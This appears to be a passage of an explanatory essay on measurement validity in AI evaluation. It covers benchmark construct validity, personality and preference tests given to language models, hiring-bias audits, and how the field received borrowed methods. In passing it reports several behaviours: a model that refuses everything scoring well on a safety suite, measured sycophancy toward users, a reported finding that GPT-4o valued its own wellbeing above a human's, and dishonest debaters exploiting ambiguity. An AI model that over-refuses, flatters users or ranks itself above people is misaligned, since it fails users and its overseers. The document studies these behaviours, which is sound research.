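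3. **Choose representative questions.** Annotators wrote the problems from varied prompts, and people checked them before release. Rewording each problem would also show whether a model depends on particular phrasing.
4. **Explain any reuse of old data.** The authors wrote new problems, so this does not arise.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Models may have seen the problems in training. When other researchers wrote a similar set, scores fell significantly, much as coached pupils might do worse on an unfamiliar exam. Keeping some problems secret would have made this easier to detect.
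6. **Use statistics to compare models.** The authors ran their models several times and reported standard deviations.
7. **Analyse the errors.** They did not do this, but later researchers classified the mistakes and used the results to improve models.
8. **Justify the claim.** The authors explain how GSM8K improves on earlier sets of maths problems, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general.

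Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths. A claim about logical reasoning would need more evidence. Whether GSM8K is valid therefore depends on which of these claims it is used to support, as Cronbach and Meehl's rule about inferences implies.

### Paperwork or better measurement?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that it changes nothing, because benchmarks mostly serve to rank models and the stronger model will probably rank higher however carefully researchers define reasoning. Wallach and colleagues answer a milder objection, that the procedure is a lot of trouble for researchers who already think about their assumptions. They reply that such researchers will find it easy, and that writing assumptions down lets other people check them.

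The definition of what a benchmark measures can change how models rank. Suppose a safety suite has five tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything averages 83%, ahead of a model that scores 75% on each test. If the definition of safety gives the two abilities equal weight, the first model scores 50% and ranks below the second. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that helps researchers find which questions, or ways of framing them, cause such reversals in existing benchmarks.

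Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens across the field, and for many narrow benchmarks the sceptic may be right. But people sometimes need more than a ranking. A hospital choosing between models that score 92% and 88% on a medical exam can probably trust the order, but it also needs to know whether either model is safe to use with patients, which the order doesn't show.

In 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" and asked authors to explain which claims their data can support, under what assumptions and with what limits. Papers that present data without such an explanation may now fall outside the track's scope. These requirements cover much of what construct validity means, though the call for papers doesn't use the term. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers of a new evaluation method should also consider whether the method would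 change the conclusions drawn from existing benchmarks. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST sought comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing, in which validity is a main concern.

*CRAwLeR* (2026), a benchmark for finding legal texts, uses the criteria from Bean and colleagues' review to criticise earlier benchmarks for convenience sampling and missing definitions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) extends the review's recommendations to how researchers report the model versions and prompting methods they tested.

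These examples show new rules and some early adopters, but not yet a general change in practice. In August 2026, *Measurement Without Validity* still said that construct validity received limited attention in AI evaluation. NeurIPS announced its decisions on the first papers under the new rules only in September. Repeating Bean and colleagues' review on those papers would show whether more authors now test their claims or only add a discussion of validity.

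## Personality questionnaires and preference tests given to language models

Psychologists have spent decades collecting evidence about what personality questionnaires measure in people. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, hoping to predict how a chatbot will behave. Others use methods from economics to try to infer what models value from the choices they make. The models' answers often look like a person's, but they may not mean the same thing.

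### How psychologists build an inventory

The best-known inventories measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe how psychologists build one:

1. Choose a population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a theory of the traits to measure.
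2. Write statements, such as "I am talkative", for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).
3. Give them to a large sample and use factor analysis to check that answers about the same trait vary together.
4. Replace statements that do not fit, and test the final set on answers that played no part in choosing it.
5. Use the scores to predict behaviour in the same population.

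Some statements are reversed. For instance, "I am quiet" counts against extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Reversed statements help identify people who agree with everything.

Even for people, personality questionnaires predict behaviour only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, which explains 4% of the variance. It reports a correlation of about 0.47, or 22% of the variance, when people are asked whether they intend to do one particular thing.

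Before using an inventory on a new group, psychologists check for measurement invariance. Factor analysis treats each answer as

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ is the loading, α is a constant and ε is the remainder. Measurement invariance means that people with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If λ were large in one group and close to zero in another, the same answer would be good evidence of extraversion in the first group and almost no evidence of it in the second.

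### When the respondent is a language model

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, but one model often gives the same answer every time. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found no variation in most of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers, even at higher temperatures. Researchers therefore usually ask a model to play many characters. The "population" is then a set of characters the researchers chose, and the results may describe how well the model plays them.

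Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case for the practice in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They combined 50 short biographies with 25 ways of wording the task to create 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models. Every respondent took a 300-item personality inventory, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. They gave the models each item separately, so the models could not stay consistent by copying their earlier answers.

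The researchers measured reliability partly with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items on a scale vary together. For Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the same-sized model without that training, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The average correlation between the two inventories' scores for the same trait showed a similar gap:

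| Model | Without instruction training | With instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o reached 0.90. Scores also correlated with other tests much as they do in people. In the largest Flan-PaLM model, for example, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement at 0.74. When the researchers asked for one of nine levels of a trait, the requested level correlated with the resulting score at an average of at least 0.80 in 11 of 12 models.

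These results show that a well-trained model can describe a character consistently. They are weaker evidence that the model has a disposition, because both inventories are openly about the same traits, and a model that recognises the topic can answer both in the same way. *AI Psychometrics* also reports good validity for a survey about online shopping, but the models' earlier answers were included in the input for each new one, which could have made the answers consistent.

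### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Suppose a model answers 4, "agree", on a five-point scale to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second statement is reverse-scored, so its answer counts as 6 − 4 = 2 and the average is 3, the middle of the scale. A researcher who saw only the average would report moderate extraversion. If the inventory had three statements like "I am talkative" for every reverse-scored one, agreeing with all of them would give (4 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 3.5, and the model would look fairly outgoing.

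Sühr and colleagues measured this habit by flipping the scores on reversed statements, then subtracting their average from the average on ordinary statements. The model in the example gets 4 − 2 = 2, while a consistent respondent gets about 0. Roughly a million people who took a 50-item test online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. About one person in nine agreed as indiscriminately as GPT-4, so only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were clearly outside the normal human range.

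The researchers then gave a 60-item inventory to the same three models under 100 personas. In a factor analysis of people's answers, the items form five groups, one per trait, with reversed items loading in the opposite direction. None of the models' answers showed this pattern. Their answers still appeared reliable, with an alpha of 0.92 for GPT-4 when it could see its earlier answers, compared with 0.87 for people. But alpha is a meaningful measure of reliability only if the items on each scale reflect a single trait, and the factor analysis did not support that.

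*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human data often fail such tests too. The figures from Sühr and colleagues partly support this. The five-factor model scored 0.71 for people and at most 0.58 for the language models on an index of fit whose usual threshold is 0.95, though the people answered a different inventory.

Newer models also do better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers with those of models simulating them. Given only demographic details, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b produced answers in which the Big Five items grouped as they do in people's answers. This is the weakest form of invariance, because the same items can belong together for people and models but depend on the trait to different degrees. Still, the failures of 2023 are no longer a good reason to say that models cannot reproduce the human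 structure. Imitating people's answers does not establish that a model also behaves as those answers suggest.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, which is about the rate expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

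Since broad traits predict little even in people, this might be a fault of the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also asked 11 models about specific behaviour, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They put the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table shows the correlation between what the models said and what they did:

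| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The best Big Five correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, even in the same conversation. Specific questions produced much higher correlations, partly because they influenced the model as an instruction would. Models described their sycophancy similarly in both settings, with a correlation of 0.59, but their actual sycophancy in one setting was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. In the last row, stronger stated intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped word associations. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive correlation across tasks.

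Card games and word associations are still unlike ordinary use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. Ratings from 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular values or traits. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was under eight open models, and used these probabilities to rank each model's values and traits. Two Big Five questionnaires gave similar trait rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the ranking from replies were only 0.26 and 0.11. For values, the correlation was 0.74 between questionnaires and about 0.3 between the questionnaires and the replies.

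Rankings of five traits are noisy, and the models scored prepared replies instead of writing their own. But with the same material, people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking. Song and colleagues also rewrote questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious, and the models' answers became less consistent. This supports the suspicion that the models had been recognising which trait each item measured.

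### From choices to utilities

Economists can avoid relying on self-description by inferring what people want from what they buy. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, now called revealed preference, in 1938. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and tea over juice has consistent preferences, which can be described by any numbers, called utilities, that rank tea first and juice last. If the person chooses juice over tea instead, the choices form a cycle. No utilities fit, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than juice, and juice than tea.

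Real choices vary from day to day, so economists use random-utility models, in which each option's utility has a random part. In the version that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, utilities follow normal distributions, and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let tea, coffee and juice have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of ½. The first column shows the resulting choices:

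| Choice | Consistent | Cyclical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tea over coffee | 84% | 84% |
| Coffee over juice | 84% | 84% |
| Tea over juice | 98% | 16% |

Even the consistent chooser produces a cycle in about 4% of sets of three independent choices, so an occasional cycle is compatible with stable preferences. The majority choices in the second column are not compatible with them, because each requires the chosen option to have a higher average than the rejected one, and all three requirements cannot be met at once.

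Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. Larger models were more consistent, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the same approach correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices across seven recent models.

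The most widely discussed result was a set of exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They fitted the utility of N lives in each country as a ln N + b. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

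A gap of 2.3 between the b values gives an exchange rate of 10 when a = 1, but about 100 when a = 0.5. Exchange rates become more extreme as a model responds less to the number of lives. A large ratio may therefore come partly from this weak response, and does not necessarily mean that the model would make such a trade.

### Wording, order and cycles

Critics who reran some of the questions found that GPT-4o-mini could reverse its choice when they swapped the options. Mazeika and colleagues reply that always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and that averaging over both orders then correctly gives 50%. This explanation is reasonable for close calls, but a strong habit of picking "A" could also hide a real preference while still averaging to 50%.

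The prompt's wording is also ambiguous. It describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", and critics suggested that a model might treat them as pieces of news. It might then choose an unexpected gift of $30 over a rescued child, because a rescue is good but happens every day. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels, so the answers are not random. But a correlation over many outcomes can be high because good outcomes stay above bad ones, even if close comparisons change.

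Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested more directly whether a model's choices fit a single set of utilities. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car. If a model usually picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice, it should pick tea over juice at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed.

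The rule assumes equal noise for every option, which Thurstone's model does not require. If juice had a variance of 8.5 in the earlier example, tea would beat coffee 84% of the time and juice only 75% of the time, with no cycle. Failing the test therefore does not by itself refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A stable cycle does refute it. Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

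One suggestion is that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, much as majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. The number of orderings needed to account for a model's choices varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. A single ordering can still predict most choices, because the two options in most pairs are not closely matched.

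Numerical answers have similar problems. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one mug and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. The answers were about what other people want, so the finding is more relevant to using models as advisers than to models' own values.

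Preference tests on language models also lack an important feature of the economic method, which is that choices have real consequences for the chooser. Samuelson's shoppers gave up money and took home goods, whereas a model that picks option A gives up and receives nothing. Mazeika and colleagues accept that they mainly study stated preferences. They also asked open-ended questions, but the answers were still statements about imaginary choices, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

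### Changing only the name

Economists can study discrimination without using self-descriptions or utilities. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap of 3.2 percentage points estimates the effect of the name.

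This design, called a correspondence audit, can be applied to a language model with little change. Johann Gaebler and colleagues used it in 2024 to test language models that rated applications for teaching jobs in an American school district, and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. In the same year, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, and found that the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests. These opposite results on race are a reason to audit the particular system an employer plans to use, with the employer's own prompt and applications.

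The audit transfers to language models better than a questionnaire does because researchers observe the decision itself. They estimate the effect of a name on a rating or an interview offer, and that effect means the same thing for a model as for an employer. They don't have to assume that a model has a trait called prejudice, or that its answers depend on that trait as a person's would. The word-association task that Kocielnik and colleagues used can also include names, but it involves no hiring decision.

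A researcher can give a model the same résumé under two different names and compare the ratings directly. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across different résumés, because an employer would notice two identical ones. But a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a model might recognise a well-known experiment. An audit of names can also miss discrimination based on other details, such as a college or a club that most applicants of one race attended.

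## How the field received borrowed methods and outside researchers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted both SHAP and the study of gender bias in GPT-2, and it publishes the reviews of papers it accepts. These reviews show which assumptions of a borrowed method AI researchers questioned and which they did not.

### The reviews of SHAP

In 2017, all three reviewers of Lundberg and Lee's paper liked its use of game theory. The first praised its "novel and sound theoretical framework" in a field where most methods had been ad hoc.

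That reviewer also checked the mathematics closely and found two faults. One was in a fast formula for assigning credit to the inputs of functions that return their largest input, such as max(a, b). Suppose a = 10 and b = 6, and that unknown values are replaced by 9 for a and 0 for b. Revealing both values raises the output from 9 to 10. All the credit belongs to a, because b is too small to affect the output whichever value is revealed first. But the formula gave b a score of 3, three times the whole change.

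The other fault was in the proof that Kernel SHAP's regression returns Shapley values. Both calculations multiply the coalition values v(S) by fixed weights and add the results, so if the weights match, the two methods agree for every model. The reviewer expected the accompanying code to compare the weights, but it compared the final scores for one model, which is much weaker evidence. Some of the code was also missing.

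The reviewer also considered it "contentious" to claim that SHAP's explanations were better than others. For example, an image filter might output zero unless the image contains a certain pattern. Given random noise, it outputs zero, and a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive scores to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. The reviewer thought that the paper's examples favoured SHAP, and asked why one comparison left out LIME. After Lundberg and Lee responded, the reviewer wrote that they had addressed these concerns and corrected the issues.

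The second reviewer found one of the conditions, that the scores add up to the prediction, too restrictive. Il Idrissi and colleagues later reached the opposite view and kept only that condition.

None of the three asked what it means for an input to be missing, which became the main dispute about SHAP, and none objected to the assumption that inputs are independent. Apart from the filter example, they mostly examined whether the theorem was correct and the algorithm fast, rather than whether a prediction resembles the payoffs Shapley had in mind.

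### A reviewer asks for the assumptions

In 2020, one of the four reviewers of Vig and colleagues' paper asked how well mediation analysis fit its new setting. The reviewer objected that the paper did not state the method's assumptions, and named several. One was no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Another was the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), under which treating one unit does not affect another and the treatment has no hidden versions.

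The reviewer suspected that residual connections, which carry each layer's vector forward to later layers, could violate the first assumption. Suppose an early neuron C feeds both a head M and the output Y, with M = C and Y = 2M + 3C. Across different prompts, Y rises by 5 whenever M rises by 1. But if a researcher overwrites M with a value 1 higher and leaves C alone, Y rises by 2, which is the head's true effect. Residual connections can therefore mislead a researcher who only observes the network, but they don't bias the estimate when the researcher sets the head directly.

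SUTVA's assumption that units don't interfere with each other also holds, because running one prompt doesn't change the model's weights or its response to the next prompt. Its assumption that the treatment has only one version is less certain. Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", which changes the gender but also removes the profession. "Boy" and "father" would be other versions of the same treatment, and they might have different effects. The reviewer raised a related worry about ill-defined interventions, and asked how the method could show that a neuron encodes one topic out of 20.

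After reading Vig and colleagues' response, the reviewer raised the score and recommended "a clear acceptance". The other three reviewers didn't mention the assumptions. They asked what developers could do with the findings, whether such simple sentences could support general conclusions, and how much computation larger models would need. The meta-review, which summarises the decision, called the use of mediation analysis "novel and interesting" and didn't mention the assumptions either. The conference gave the paper a spotlight presentation.

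Vig and colleagues only partly followed the reviewer's advice. In the main text of the published paper, they state neither the no-confounding assumption nor SUTVA. They do discuss the limits of treating gender as binary, as the reviewer had asked, and they corrected an error the reviewer had found in a worked example, changing a probability from 0.04 to 0.03.

Vig and colleagues gave an answer in the longer version of November 2020. They explain that researchers usually need identification assumptions because they observe each person under only one treatment, but a language model can process the same sentence under any intervention. They also tested five models outside the GPT-2 family, in line with the reviewer's suggestion to try other architectures.

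This is a good answer to the worry about confounding, but it doesn't address different versions of the treatment or whether a network still works normally after someone overwrites part of it. More than five years later, Lin and Liu were still asking interpretability researchers to state their assumptions.

### Prizes and missing rejections

Some papers that borrowed openly from other fields have won prizes. In 2017, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave its Best Paper Award to Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions, which its abstract calls "a classic technique from robust statistics". In 2024, the language-processing conference ACL gave a best-paper award to Lesci and colleagues' difference-in-differences study of memorisation.

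Koh and Liang's paper won a prize, although they acknowledge in the abstract that the theory breaks down for non-convex models, such as most neural networks. A prize is therefore not evidence that a method's assumptions carried over.

The record is also a selected sample, covering papers that NeurIPS accepted and two that won awards. NeurIPS did not publish reviews of rejected papers in those years, so the record would look much the same if reviewers had regularly rejected unfamiliar methods from economics or psychology. It probably also makes reviewers seem easier to persuade than they were, because papers whose critics stayed unconvinced were less likely to be accepted.

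OpenReview, a website that hosts reviews for several conferences, includes many rejected papers. Researchers could use it to collect all submissions that import a method from a given list of disciplines, and compare their acceptance rate and reasons for rejection with those of similar papers that borrow nothing. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Without it, the public reviews show how some successful imports fared, but not whether the field is welcoming.

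### Who carried the methods across

Computer scientists led most of the imports, but some had help from researchers in the field the method came from. Daniel Nevo, who wrote the mediation paper with six co-authors, is a statistician. He has a first degree in statistics and economics and a doctorate in statistics from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and he was a postdoctoral fellow in biostatistics and epidemiology at Harvard from 2015 to 2018 (Nevo, 2023). His research covers causal inference and survival analysis in biomedical settings (Tel Aviv University, *Dr. Daniel Nevo*).

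Confounding and SUTVA are everyday concerns in that field, so their omission from the paper's main text was probably deliberate, for the reasons later given in the longer version, rather than an oversight by computer scientists who had never heard of them.

Pietro Lesci, first author on the memorisation study, moved from economics to machine learning. In an online profile, Lesci describes taking two degrees in economics and starting to move towards machine learning in 2018, during a traineeship at the European Central Bank. Lesci then worked in data science at the consulting firm Bain for a year and a half, and began a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge in 2021. A formal biography gives the master's degree as Economic and Social Sciences, from Bocconi University in Milan.

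Other researchers borrowed methods without leaving their own field. Hanna Wallach, a computer scientist, led the adaptation of the political scientists' four-level measurement procedure. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues announced their work on safety benchmarks in 2026, they noted that psychometricians had spent decades on similar problems in people and wrote, "We can probably steal some tools from this literature!"

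Lesci and colleagues numbered their main assumptions, as economists usually do. The mediation paper by Vig and colleagues did not state its assumptions in the main text, although it also had an author from a discipline where researchers routinely do so. The difference may come from the problems they studied. Lesci and colleagues could not observe what the same training run would have produced without a text, so they needed assumptions to fill the gap. Vig and colleagues could run every comparison they wanted. Two papers are too few to separate the effect of the researchers' training from the effect of the problem.

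### Invitations to outsiders

Some AI researchers have asked other disciplines for people as well as methods. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which discusses training methods that rely on human judgement, such as a debate in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. Whether the honest system wins depends partly on how the person reasons and which biases the other system can exploit.

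Language models were then too weak to debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge. They wanted social scientists because they were skilled at designing such experiments, and that skill is harder to copy from a textbook than a formula. OpenAI researchers organised debates between people, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could escape by being ambiguous and that they had added a form of cross-examination to prevent this. However, that work was about supervising AI systems, not explaining what happens inside them.

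The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, which began in 2022, recruits more widely. It pairs researchers who study such systems with mentors in AI safety. One project connected with the programme did examine the inside of a network. In 2024, the neuroscientist Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with hidden states. They found that a linear map could recover, from the network's activations, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. The theory behind this work came from physics rather than the social sciences.

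In *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026), Maleki, Sen and colleagues encourage their fellow statisticians to work on interpretability, among other parts of AI. Most of the 12 authors work in statistics or biostatistics departments, and they wrote the article for a collection on open problems in statistics. They compare the search for a circuit to variable selection, in which a statistician looks for the few variables that matter among thousands. They worry that many findings rest on small sets of examples, which makes it easy to pick examples that fit.

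They suggest several contributions:

- a measure of the "variance explained" by a circuit, similar to R² in regression;
- corrections for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons;
- methods for inferring the connections between parts of a network from its activations and from experiments that disable parts.

The second suggestion is clearly useful because it addresses the error behind the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. The first needs more care. In the earlier example of two neurons that each copy the input, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the output on every ordinary input. Either neuron alone would therefore explain 100% of the variance, and the measure could not show that the network contains both pathways.

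Maleki and colleagues also describe a probe's accuracy as evidence against the hypothesis that activations are independent of the property being predicted. That hypothesis is too easy to reject, because probes beat chance even on networks with random weights.

Interpretability researchers had already learned this lesson, and Shi and colleagues had published formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. The statisticians don't mention those tests when they discuss interpretability. Outsiders can overlook existing work too, so this invitation would probably achieve more as a joint project than as a list of problems for statisticians to solve alone.

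Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), a group of deep-learning theorists, made a similar offer in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They hope to develop a mathematical theory of how networks learn. They compare their subject to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and argue that the two communities should work together.

### Old ideas under new names

Critics have also faulted mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, for ignoring work in a much closer field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study language models. The older one grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with text. It had its own workshop by 2018 and its own track at the ACL conference by 2020.

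The other group began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the most common way of explaining image classifiers. In 2021, the group turned to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

The newcomers often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, which made the community hard for other researchers to follow.

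NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were repeating old work. In 2023, Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". That same year, Stephen Casper argued from within AI safety that researchers there had isolated themselves and renamed existing ideas. One of his examples was the study of neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which overlaps with older research on disentangling the factors a network represents.

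Saphra and Wiegreffe connect several popular ideas to earlier work:

| Later work | Earlier work |
| --- | --- |
| Activation patching, which a popular guide credited to a 2022 paper | The same technique in two papers from 2020, one of them by Vig and colleagues |
| Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour | Arithmetic with word vectors, from 2013 |
| Induction heads, from 2022 | Descriptions of single attention heads with predictable behaviour, from 2019 |
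| Sparse autoencoders for language models, from 2023 | Sparse representations of words, from 2018 |

Some rows are stronger examples of reinvention than others. The first is a plain error of attribution. In the third, the later researchers also explained how pairs of heads work together, which was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe write about the quarrel as participants, since they have also published in the older tradition and some of their evidence is social media posts, but anyone can check the dates.

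A wrong attribution can do harm beyond denying someone credit. The guide's source for patching was Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on editing facts. A reader who instead traced patching back to 2020 would have found it called causal mediation analysis and presented with Pearl's definitions. Vig and colleagues warn in the longer version of their paper that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the head and the rest of the network do not interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not measure how large those interactions can be until 2026. I doubt that the new name alone caused the delay, but it made the warning harder to find.

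The history of control experiments is similar. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that by 2019, NLP researchers knew that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found a related fault in the automated scores for sparse autoencoders.

There are reasonable replies to the charge of insularity. Olah's term marked a real difference in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated. The neglect was partly mutual, since few NLP researchers took part in the forums where the newcomers published, and many did not know the community existed. Some people in AI safety had also argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help developers build more dangerous systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the newer community with much of the field's popularity and the energy and opportunities it brought.

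The two groups have since moved closer. Many NLP researchers now call their work mechanistic, partly because the label attracts students and funding. Researchers from the newer community publish more often at general machine-learning conferences, and their meetings often include speakers from the older one. At a panel in 2023, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, conceded that the newer community had not made the same effort with specialised NLP venues. ACL's preprint policy had been one deterrent, but the association has since changed it.
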